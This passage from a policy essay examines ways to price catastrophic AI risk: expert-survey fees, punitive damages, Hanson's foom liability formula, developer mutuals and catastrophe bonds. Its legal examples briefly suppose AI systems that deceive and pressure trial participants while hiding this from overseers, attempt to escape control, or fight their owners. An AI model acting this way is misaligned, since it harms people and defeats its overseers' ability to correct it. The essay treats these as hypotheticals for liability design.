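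Suppose 100 experts choose between two estimates of a disaster's probability, 1 in 1,000 ("high") and 1 in 100,000 ("low"). Thirty answer "high" and predict that 30 percent of the group will do so. The other 70 answer "low" and predict that only 15 percent will answer "high". The geometric means of the predictions are 18.47 percent for "high" and 80.19 percent for "low". With α equal to 1, the scores are:

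| Answer | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Low | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.21 |

"High" scores better because it was surprisingly common, even though most experts disagreed with it. When α is 1, the group's scores always add up to zero, so the agency could make the payments by moving money between experts.

Experts do best by answering honestly because each expert's own opinion is evidence of what the others think. An expert who has seen worrying evidence will suspect that others have too, and so will expect "high" to be more common than the group predicts. Likewise, an expert who has seen reassuring evidence will expect "low" to be more common than predicted. This works only if each expert believes that most of the others will be honest, so Trout would make sure that the great majority of them were independent and had no stake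 in the fee.

### Where the survey could fail

Developers have a stake in the fee. Suppose the disaster in the example would cost $1 trillion and the agency averages the 100 answers, which gives a fee of $307 million per run. A developer that believed "high" but answered "low" would reduce its fee by $9.9 million and lose about 0.62 points. Each point would have to be worth about $16 million to make honesty the better choice. Trout accepts that the payments might have to be very large. At $16 million per point, each expert who honestly answered "low" would owe $3.3 million, so the agency would have to apply such a high rate only to developers.

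Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee. The developer then couldn't lower its fee by playing down the risk. Developers might still agree to play it down together, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, because a higher estimate would raise its competitors' fees. For the same reason, though, a developer could gain by exaggerating the danger.

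Collusion is a problem even without the fee. Lehmann explains that respondents can sometimes earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers as by telling the truth. In an experiment with a simpler relative of the serum, participants who played repeatedly soon learned to do this, and people who received a flat payment were more honest. Trout would fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers. But there are only a few leading developers, and they would answer similar questions every year.

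Trout would also ban participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because the serum works poorly when people already know what others think. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to language models, notes that Prelec identified this weakness and another that arises when people give the same answer for different reasons. Both weaknesses could affect a survey of AI experts. They often publish their risk estimates, and two of them may give the same number even though one fears terrorists and the other fears that the system itself will escape control.

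Experiments with the serum have produced some encouraging results. In one, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings, but those who really had to donate gave 44 percent. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn the most money, said 47 percent, close to the real donations. However, Lehmann points out that most such studies never explained the scoring to participants, so they tested whether people believed the claim rather than whether the scoring worked. A developer facing a $307 million fee would hire someone to check whether honest answers really did earn the most. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any for policy yet.

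The serum rewards honest beliefs whether or not they are accurate. If every expert underestimated the risk by a factor of 100, their honest answers would make the fee 100 times too low, and no loss would reveal the mistake until the disaster happened.

Simpler methods share this weakness. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested one that pays people more for predicting the estimates of a group of skilled forecasters. Lehmann reports that on questions with known answers, these people were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the actual outcomes. That is a good result for a method that is easy to explain, but the skilled forecasters had a record of being right about ordinary events, and nobody has such a record on extinction.

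### Spending the fees on safety research

Because no victim will need the money, the government can spend it on making the disaster less likely. Trout recommends using part of it for safety research that developers need in order to lower their fees. Because developers are reluctant to pay for research that their rivals can also use, he would match their contributions through quadratic funding, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, it receives

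F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

and the government pays the difference between F and the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (4 × √1,000,000)² = $16 million, of which $12 million is public money.

| Contributions | Project receives | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Two developers give $2 million each | $8 million | $4 million |
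| Four developers give $1 million each | $16 million | $12 million |

The formula corrects for each developer considering only its own benefit. When four developers give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them adds four dollars to the project. A developer that receives a quarter of the benefit will therefore keep giving until another dollar of research is worth one dollar to the four of them together. This is the best level of funding for the group, and the formula also produces it when the contributions are unequal.

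The public also benefits from safety research but does not help fund it. Trout's fee makes up for this, because research that reduces the public's risk also reduces what developers pay. But the fee gives developers no reason to support research that uncovers new dangers, since the findings would lead experts to raise their risk estimates. The government would have to fund that research separately.

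Quadratic funding is also easy to cheat. A developer that gave $4 million through four subsidiaries posing as separate companies would get $16 million for its project, and with 100 subsidiaries it would get $400 million. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defenses against this and against developers that agree to fund one another's projects. But AI developers are few and well known, so the fraud is easier to spot than it would be among thousands of anonymous donors.

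### Pricing dangerous pathogen research

Biologists faced a similar problem after 2012, when research groups announced they had made H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in people, spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while opponents feared it could start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014 and commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

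In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed pricing the risk of research and leaving scientists to judge the benefits. The cost of each grant would include an independent estimate of the project's expected damage. Suppose a $1 million experiment has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, the expected damage is $10 million, so reviewers would treat the experiment as costing $11 million. If a safer method reduced the chance to 1 in a billion, the cost would fall to $1.1 million.

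One way to charge laboratories for the risk is to make them strictly liable and require them to buy insurance. In a later version of the proposal, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie noted that no working market for such insurance existed. Even the largest reinsurers could not pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people. They suggested capping the liability and leaving the most extreme risks to regulators. In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke proposed allowing risky pandemic research only if private insurers agreed to cover it, which would amount to a ban for as long as they refused.

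Alternatively, the state could assess the risk and charge a fee that goes to the agencies that would respond to a pandemic. This works even if nobody can trace the disaster to a laboratory, for example because terrorists used a method they had read about in a journal. Gryphon judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be at least as large as the risk from accidents. However, researchers or politicians might pressure the assessors, who would have no money of their own at stake.

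The three researchers wanted the government to increase research budgets to cover the charges. Scientists would still have an incentive to choose safer methods, because they could spend the savings on more research.

Farquhar and colleagues also worried that laboratories would hide accidents if reporting them led to higher charges. They suggested ignoring recent accidents when setting the charges, though accidents and near misses are some of the best evidence about the risk. Trout's fee would create the same conflict, because a developer that reported an attempted escape by one of its models would give the experts a reason to raise its fee.

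These risks are probably easier to estimate in biology than in AI. An accidental pandemic requires a known series of events, such as a laboratory infection that spreads outside the laboratory, and there are at least some records of laboratory accidents. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe, or records of how often each step happens.

### Suing over near misses

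The main alternative to an advance fee is to use lawsuits over smaller harms. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but a system that deceives people might have done something far worse.

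Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the harm the victims suffered, to make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion. Each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. Lawmakers could also send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, as Weil suggests elsewhere.

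In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ).

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, Cₚ is the harm to this victim, and Cₜ is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. Eₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all such injuries. Eₚ is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would reduce that risk by only 10 percent.

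The size of the award depends heavily on what Cₜ means. Suppose the system had only a 10 percent chance of causing a harm that a court could deal with, like the one in the clinical trial. If the jury divides $2 billion among the actual victims, the developer's expected payment was only $200 million, a tenth of the expected loss. The jury would have to award $20 billion to make up for the 90 percent chance of no lawsuit. The formula gives $20 billion if Cₜ is the $1 million of harm that the developer should have expected. But Weil also suggests using the $10 million of harm that the system actually did, which gives $2 billion.

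### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

Trout raises four objections to this plan. Weil has addressed most of them, mainly in response to other people.

The plan would be new in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil agrees that this is a serious obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that are many times the actual harm. In the clinical trial example, the award would be 200 times the actual harm. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make the change but legislatures could. He said a statute might satisfy the Constitution by giving companies fair warning.

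Trout also doubts that courts will find many small harms that are closely related to the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts that his plan fails if developers do not expect such cases, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare. Trout's objection seems to be the most serious one, because a system that could cause a catastrophe may also be able to hide its misbehavior until the catastrophe happens, and a developer might fix the small, visible failures without making the system much safer.

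Trout expects juries' estimates of the risk to be inconsistent and to miss much of the available information. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. He argues that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is a good answer if there are many cases, but a developer that expects only one may care more about finding a sympathetic jury.

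Finally, Trout thinks punitive damages would give developers such an indirect signal that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Persuading a jury that the risk was 0.02 percent rather than 0.2 percent would save the developer in the example $1.8 billion. But developers would also have reason to spend money influencing the experts who set Trout's fee.

Weil's objection to a fee is that AI has no equivalent of a ton of carbon dioxide. Every ton does the same damage, so a government can tax it without knowing who emitted it. Two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and the difference may become clear only after one fails. He is right that a court would have more information than a survey provides, but the fee also covers dangers that give no warning.

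Some problems affect both approaches. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) notes that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that the threat of damages has little influence on government officials. A government that took over the leading developers would be paying the fee to itself.

### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version of punitive damages in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which a system tries to escape control and fails. He would hold owners strictly liable for the harm in these cases, require them to insure, and set the damages at

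D = (M + H) × Fᴺ.

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M and F. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

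Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3, and the harm is $10 million. If three conditions apply, the damages are ($10 million + $1 million) × 3³ = $297 million. If all eight apply, they are about $72 billion.

Hanson wanted a rule that would be costly for developers if the danger was real and cheap if it was not. The formula doesn't require a jury to estimate the chance of extinction, but it leaves much open to dispute. In the example, deciding that a system was "agentic" would triple the bill, and Weil notes that many of the conditions are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weight them equally. In a blog reply, also titled *foom liability*, the writer at first saw the rule as close to a total ban on advanced AI. On reflection, the writer supported it as a modest improvement on a pause or ban, with compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious developers.

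### The price of eight billion lives

Any fee for extinction has to put a value on everyone alive. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives come to

8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $80 quadrillion.

The fee is this amount multiplied by the yearly chance of extinction.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Yearly fee | Fee divided by everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | 1 cent |
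| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $100,000 |

The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so the fee for a risk of about 1.5 in 1,000 would exceed that.

The smaller fees in the table are easier to defend than the larger ones. The $10 million figure reflects how much Americans will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, such as $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Not everyone would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance, because most people in the world earn less than that in a year. Average income worldwide is perhaps a sixth of the American average, and reducing the value of a life in proportion would cut every fee to a sixth. However, many people would object to valuing poor people's lives less, and the calculation already leaves out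 everyone who might be born later.

If the risk of extinction is high enough, the fee is in effect a ban. A developer that expected to earn $100 billion a year would stop work if its yearly risk of causing extinction were above 1 in 800,000. In a similar example from Weil, a developer has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion and the expected loss to the world is $80 billion, so the fee would rightly stop the developer.

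The fee could also stop projects that are worth the risk. Suppose a model would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits a year, but its developer would earn only $100 billion of that. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 200,000, the fee would be $400 billion. The world would be $600 billion better off with the model, but the developer would give it up. For this kind of problem, Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits directly. The government would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, which Gryphon could not do for pathogen research.

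The same arithmetic limits punitive damages. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify an award of $80 billion, and a 1-in-100,000 chance would justify $800 billion, which would bankrupt nearly any company. A developer can therefore be unable to pay the damages that Weil designed to solve the judgment-proof problem. A fee avoids this because the government can require payment before a developer starts training.

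### Whose estimate sets the fee

Informed people disagree widely about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting ordinary events, put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers.

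| Estimate | Average yearly risk | Yearly fee for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | About 1 in 20,500 | $3.9 trillion |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | About 1 in 2,600 | $31 trillion |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 1 in 100 | More than $800 trillion |

The highest fee is more than 200 times the lowest, and even the lowest is far more than AI developers earn. The 2022 forecasts predate ChatGPT, so the forecasters may have changed their minds. Some researchers would set the fee close to zero. Weil mentioned Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as someone who did not really believe in the risk.

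These figures cover all AI development over many years, while Trout would charge for each training run separately. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so a fee based on his views might be modest for today's models and prohibitive for a much more capable one.

When experts disagree this widely, the fee can depend more on how the agency combines their answers than on the answers themselves. Suppose 70 experts put the yearly risk at 1 in a million and 30 put it at 1 in 100. The median gives a fee of $80 billion, while the average gives about $240 trillion. The average is the right choice if every expert is equally likely to be correct. But the 70 less worried experts then account for only $56 billion of the $240 trillion, so in practice whoever chose the panel would set the fee.

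A government could avoid an accidental ban by charging a small fraction of the expected loss. A fee of one-thousandth of the loss implied by the median superforecaster's estimate would cost the industry $3.9 billion a year. A developer responsible for a tenth of the risk would owe $390 million and could save $195 million by halving its share. That saving would justify many precautions, though probably not a long delay in releasing a valuable model. A reduced fee also depends less on knowing the true level of risk. Experts who disagree a hundredfold about the danger may still agree on which of two developers is more careful, and the agency could charge that developer less.

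## Pools and bonds proposed for AI developers

Even a reduced fee needs a government agency to estimate the risk and collect the money. Most of the recent proposals for AI rely more on the developers, who would insure one another or pay investors to take on part of the risk. Many of them use ideas from the American nuclear pool.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer. This mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong. A mutual would have a reason to investigate, since its members would pay for the next accident.

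*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the mutual would be financed. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, led the report, whose 37 authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the plan, the mutual would be a nonprofit that covers only catastrophes. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would lend it expertise and some capital, but developers would have to supply most of the money. The government would pay for losses too large for the mutual.

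For insuring AI agents, the same report gives a pricing formula that, in outline, is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

The adjustments reflect the system's features, the industry that uses it, and the danger that one fault will cause many claims at once. If expected claims after these adjustments are $90 million and the insurer wants a 10 percent margin, the premium is $100 million. A nonprofit mutual could charge $90 million plus its expenses.

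The coalition behind the report prefers to measure exposure by how much customers use a model rather than by the company's revenue. Usage is a sensible measure for harm caused by customers' AI agents, but it would leave out the risk of a model escaping during testing, before it had any customers. A mutual that covered such an escape would also need to consider how much computing power was used to develop the model and what the model could do.

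Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40 percent according to what their engineers find. If a developer paid $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, the upper end of the range that insurers gave Trout, a 40 percent discount would save it $80 million a year, easily enough to pay for the $10 million precaution in earlier examples.

However, the mutual would build up money slowly. Five members paying $200 million each would contribute $1 billion a year, so the mutual would need almost 16 years without a claim to collect as much as the nuclear operators have pledged. To cover a large accident sooner, it would need large initial deposits, reinsurance, or binding promises from members to pay more after an accident.

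### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the law require developers to pay for one another's disasters, whether or not they formed an insurer. The company at fault would pay until it ran out of money or reached some other threshold, and the other leading developers would cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which charge surviving insurers for a bankrupt insurer's unpaid claims.

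Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Suppose a disaster costs $50 billion and the company at fault can pay only $10 billion. If the other four companies have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion of the remaining $40 billion.

The culprit could lose everything before its rivals pay anything, so it keeps more of its incentive to be careful than it would under the nuclear pool's equal shares. The rivals would also have a reason to watch one another. Friedman expects they might form a mutual or share safety techniques, since a safer rival would lower everyone's expected bill.

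The risk scores are the weak part because, like other charges based on activity, they would make a careful developer owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Without a ceiling on the shares, one company's mistake could also bankrupt a well-run competitor. Lenders would probably charge the whole industry more for that risk. Higher borrowing costs would discourage some dangerous expansion but also make it harder for a safer newcomer to raise money.

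### Layers with the government on top

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters. The nuclear operators' pool, by contrast, exists for rare disasters. Private insurers can learn to price recurring losses from experience, so a pool seems less necessary for those losses. If the government covered losses above that level, developers would also have little of their own money at stake in a catastrophe.

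Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS would have the industry pay more before the government does. Each developer would have about $500 million of private cover, the industry would contribute tens of billions more, at the low end of that range, after an accident, and the government would pay beyond that. Allen attributes these amounts to the coalition's report. That report gives similar figures for nuclear power, about $500 million and $13 billion, and calls the proportions in its own AI scheme illustrative. The amounts therefore seem to be based more on nuclear precedent than on an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

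Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop but not activate it yet. The first steps would be a national database of AI incidents and a map of the losses that businesses cannot insure. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about the insurability of AI are exaggerated and expect a private market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing.

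That reply leaves out the expected cost of a free backstop and the moral hazard it creates. The coalition wants the government to get something in return, such as premiums, security requirements or more openness about models. The government could also give insurers summary scores that they could not produce themselves, drawn from its classified tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

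Both papers describe the Price-Anderson Act as providing federal coverage above the industry's own. For large reactors, that federal coverage effectively ended in 1982, so an AI scheme with guaranteed federal coverage would give developers more than nuclear operators get.

| Proposal | Who pays | When the money moves | Who pays above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Members, with some reinsurance | Premiums before an accident | The government |
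| Friedman's shared liability | The company at fault, then its rivals | After a disaster | Victims, if the whole industry runs out of money |
| Stetler's three layers | Developers, through insurance and a pool | Insurance premiums before an accident | The government |
| CSIS's staged backstop | Private insurers, then the industry | Premiums before an accident, assessments after it | The government |

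Each of these schemes needs some idea of how large the losses could be. Carpenter's plan to have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as they already do for terrorist attacks, would help provide one, though it would not raise any money itself. If the government described an AI-driven attack on the power grid, for example, each insurer could work out which of its policies would have to pay. Such exercises show who would bear a loss much better than they show how likely the loss is, so they could help set the size of a pool but not a fair premium.

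### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster, and they lose it if the disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil adapt them to AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A bond would work as follows:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bond to investors such as hedge funds.
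2. The entity holds the investors' money as collateral, in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the entity uses some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

Because the collateral is already in place, it would still be there if every AI company went bankrupt, whereas a retrospective premium can be collected only if the company that promised it can still pay. But the bond would pay no more than its collateral. The developer would owe any further damages, and the victims or the government would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

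The size of the coupon would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. A developer with a poor rating would pay a surcharge. The index would draw on the work of groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would also have to publish measurements of their risks and let in outside auditors.

A standards authority or an industry consortium could run the index. Six months later, Weil himself objected to developers choosing the organizations that verify their safety, and that objection would apply to a consortium. He prefers insurers because they lose money if they misjudge a developer. Bond investors would too, but they would need enough expertise to notice when the index overstated a developer's safety.

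#### From the coupon to the cover

Reti and Weil calculate the coupon, as a percentage of the collateral, as

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss).

They assume that investors can expect to lose 2 percent of the collateral a year. Risk multiples for existing catastrophe bonds have been roughly 2 to 5, and they use 4 to 6 because the risk from AI is new and uncertain. This gives a coupon between

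2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%.

They then suppose that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each pay $10 million a year, for a total of $50 million. At 14 percent, this would support $50 million / 0.14 ≈ $357 million of collateral, which they round to $350 million. At 10 percent, it would support $500 million.

The developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. On $500 million of collateral, for example, they might pay investors $50 million a year, of which $10 million would cover the expected loss and $40 million would be the reward for taking an uncertain risk. The high price would strengthen the incentive to be careful, provided the index was accurate. With $100 million of cover, a risk multiple of 5 and an expected loss of 2 percent, a developer would pay a coupon of 12 percent, or $12 million a year. If it halved the expected loss to 1 percent,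 the coupon would fall to 6 percent. The developer would save $6 million a year, although the expected payout would fall by only $1 million.

A $500 million bond would cover only 0.25 percent of a $200 billion disaster. Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required developers to issue bonds. At the same coupon rates, a market of that size would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year.

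#### What would trigger a payment

The bond has to define the event that costs investors their money. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Reflects who caused the harm | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount | Pays quickly | The event may be a poor sign of a catastrophe |
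| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Avoids disputes over which company was at fault | Weakens each developer's reason to be careful |

They suggest combining the triggers. Certain technical failures would move the collateral into escrow, where neither side could use it, and the entity would pay it out once a court had confirmed liability. This would stop investors from withdrawing the money during a long lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court. Releasing part of the money immediately would help them more, but it would risk paying for an event that turned out to be harmless.

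#### Whether investors would buy them

Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably reduce the value of AI companies while also wiping out the bond. Reti and Weil suggest that investors protect themselves by betting against technology shares. But that bet loses money whenever the shares rise, as they may well do in a year without a disaster, so investors might demand a higher coupon to cover those losses.

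*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is less optimistic about the bonds. They supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, because holding the full payout in advance is expensive. Investors also could not price a developer's bond until someone had studied the developer closely, and the developer would know far more than they did. Reti and Weil argue that weak demand would itself be informative, because it might mean the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not understand the product.

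Reti and Weil also expect the bonds to make human extinction less likely. This could happen if the index rewarded precautions that protect against both insured disasters and extinction. The bond itself would give investors no extra reason to worry about extinction, since they could never lose more than the collateral.

### Five developers in place of 95 reactors

The nuclear pool can raise about $15.8 billion, because operators owe up to $165.9 million for each of its 95 reactors. To match that total, five AI developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion. At $165.9 million each, they would raise only $830 million.

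| | 95 reactors | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's maximum share | $165.9 million | $3.2 billion |
| Most each would pay per year, at the nuclear pool's pace | $24.7 million | $469 million |
| Share of the pool lost if one member cannot pay | About 1% | 20% |
| What a member saves by reducing the pool's expected costs by $10 million | About $105,000 | $2 million |

The largest developers can afford to promise $3.2 billion. A utility with 20 reactors already owes about as much, and Anthropic raised 25 times that amount when it went public. The AI companies could therefore support a much larger pool than the nuclear operators do. But if five members split the cost equally, a $200 billion disaster would cost each of them $40 billion. A $16 trillion disaster, on the scale of COVID-19, would cost each $3.2 trillion, almost twice Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

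A pool with few members gives each one more reason to be careful. With five developers, each would keep a fifth of what its precautions saved the pool, while the owner of one reactor keeps about a ninety-fifth in the nuclear pool. Each developer would also have a large financial stake in its rivals' safety. If each of the five had a 1 percent chance per year of an accident that used up the pool, each would pay an average of about $158 million a year, including $126 million for accidents at the other four.

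Having only five companies also makes the pool less reliable. If the company at fault went bankrupt, the other four would contribute only $12.6 billion in total, unless the rules made them cover the missing share. A pool of reactors would still have 99 percent of its money after losing one member.

The remaining members might be in financial trouble too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80 percent of the market for supplying models to businesses, according to the coalition's report, and a disaster at one of them could make customers distrust all three. Regulators might order similar models offline, much as Japan's reactors stopped running after Fukushima. The developers would then owe billions while their income was falling. The coalition also worries that investment in AI may be a bubble, which could burst and leave members unable to pay even without an accident.

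### Rivals with secrets

A mutual insurer can judge its members' risks only if they disclose a great deal. Utilities that serve different regions lose little by explaining how they run their reactors, but AI developers compete for the same customers. Much of what an inspector would want to know, including how a company trained its model and how its safeguards failed, could help a competitor.

Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms insure one another even though they compete, so rivalry does not rule out a mutual. But a law firm can report its mistakes without revealing how to copy its business, which may be harder for an AI developer. An AI mutual could restrict sensitive details to its own staff and share general lessons with members. That would work better for routine inspections than for the peer reviews Trout, Kvist and Dattani want, because rivals would need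 enough detail to judge what had gone wrong.

Cooperation among rivals also raises antitrust problems. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts or coercion. A mutual could probably charge a risky member more with little legal risk. But if the law required insurance and the mutual was the only seller, refusing to cover a competitor of its members would shut that company down. An agreement among members to delay their next models would also look like an agreement to limit competition, even if safety was the reason. Congress could explicitly authorize the mutual and let rejected companies appeal to a regulator.

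### Free models and foreign companies

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. They may earn no revenue from those copies and cannot see how often people use them, so charges based on sales or usage would be too low. They also cannot withdraw a model they discover is dangerous, and somebody else may have removed its safeguards. For these models, a payment before release makes more sense than a premium that the insurer adjusts every year, because the decision to publish is usually the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

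Foreign developers would be hard to bring into an American pool, although a government could make insurance a condition of doing business. Allen's paper gives an example from oil shipping. Nearly all major ports require tankers to have liability insurance. When the United States and its allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it and Iran's exports fell sharply.

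The United States could similarly require foreign AI companies to prove they are covered before selling to American businesses. This would put pressure on a company that runs its model as a paid service, but much less on one whose model Americans can download for free. An accident abroad could also harm Americans even if the company had never done business in the United States.

China, by contrast, is expanding AI insurance to speed up the adoption of favored technologies. Its March 2026 guidelines call for a national reserve to support insurance for them. The largest state-controlled property insurer already covers some claims over AI-generated content, such as copyright infringement and damage to reputations. These policies do not provide a catastrophe fund that an American pool could join.

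### What counts as one AI disaster

An AI accident may be much harder to identify than a nuclear accident, which happens at a known site and releases measurable radiation. If a company's AI agent makes a costly error, the fault may lie in the underlying model or in how the company set it up. The coalition says it is often impossible to tell which without proper technical records.

Counting accidents is also difficult. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two. For AI, the count could determine whether a pool pays anything. Suppose a faulty model causes $1 million of damage at each of 20,000 businesses, and the pool pays only when one event costs more than $500 million. The pool pays if the fault counts as a single $20 billion event, but not if each business's loss counts as a separate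 event.

Allen therefore wants Congress to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official decides. He cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024. A narrow definition would avoid some of these disputes but could leave out a disaster that nobody had imagined.

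### US policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has shown more interest in liability than in insurance pools. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

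The administration may have trouble carrying out this threat. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on cybersecurity and defective products may be too weak. Few court decisions address how careful developers must be, or whether the developer or the business using the model should pay when an AI agent causes harm. An insurer would struggle to price a liability policy because it could not tell which losses its customer would have to pay for.

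A month later, on November 12, the task force softened its position. Its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report them (Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The advice did not cover lawsuits by victims. More reporting could eventually help insurers set prices, but companies would have less to fear from regulators in the meantime.

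Major AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, have also signed a non-binding accord with the president that endorses outside auditors and safety precautions. In July the administration had been considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea was based on Finra, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

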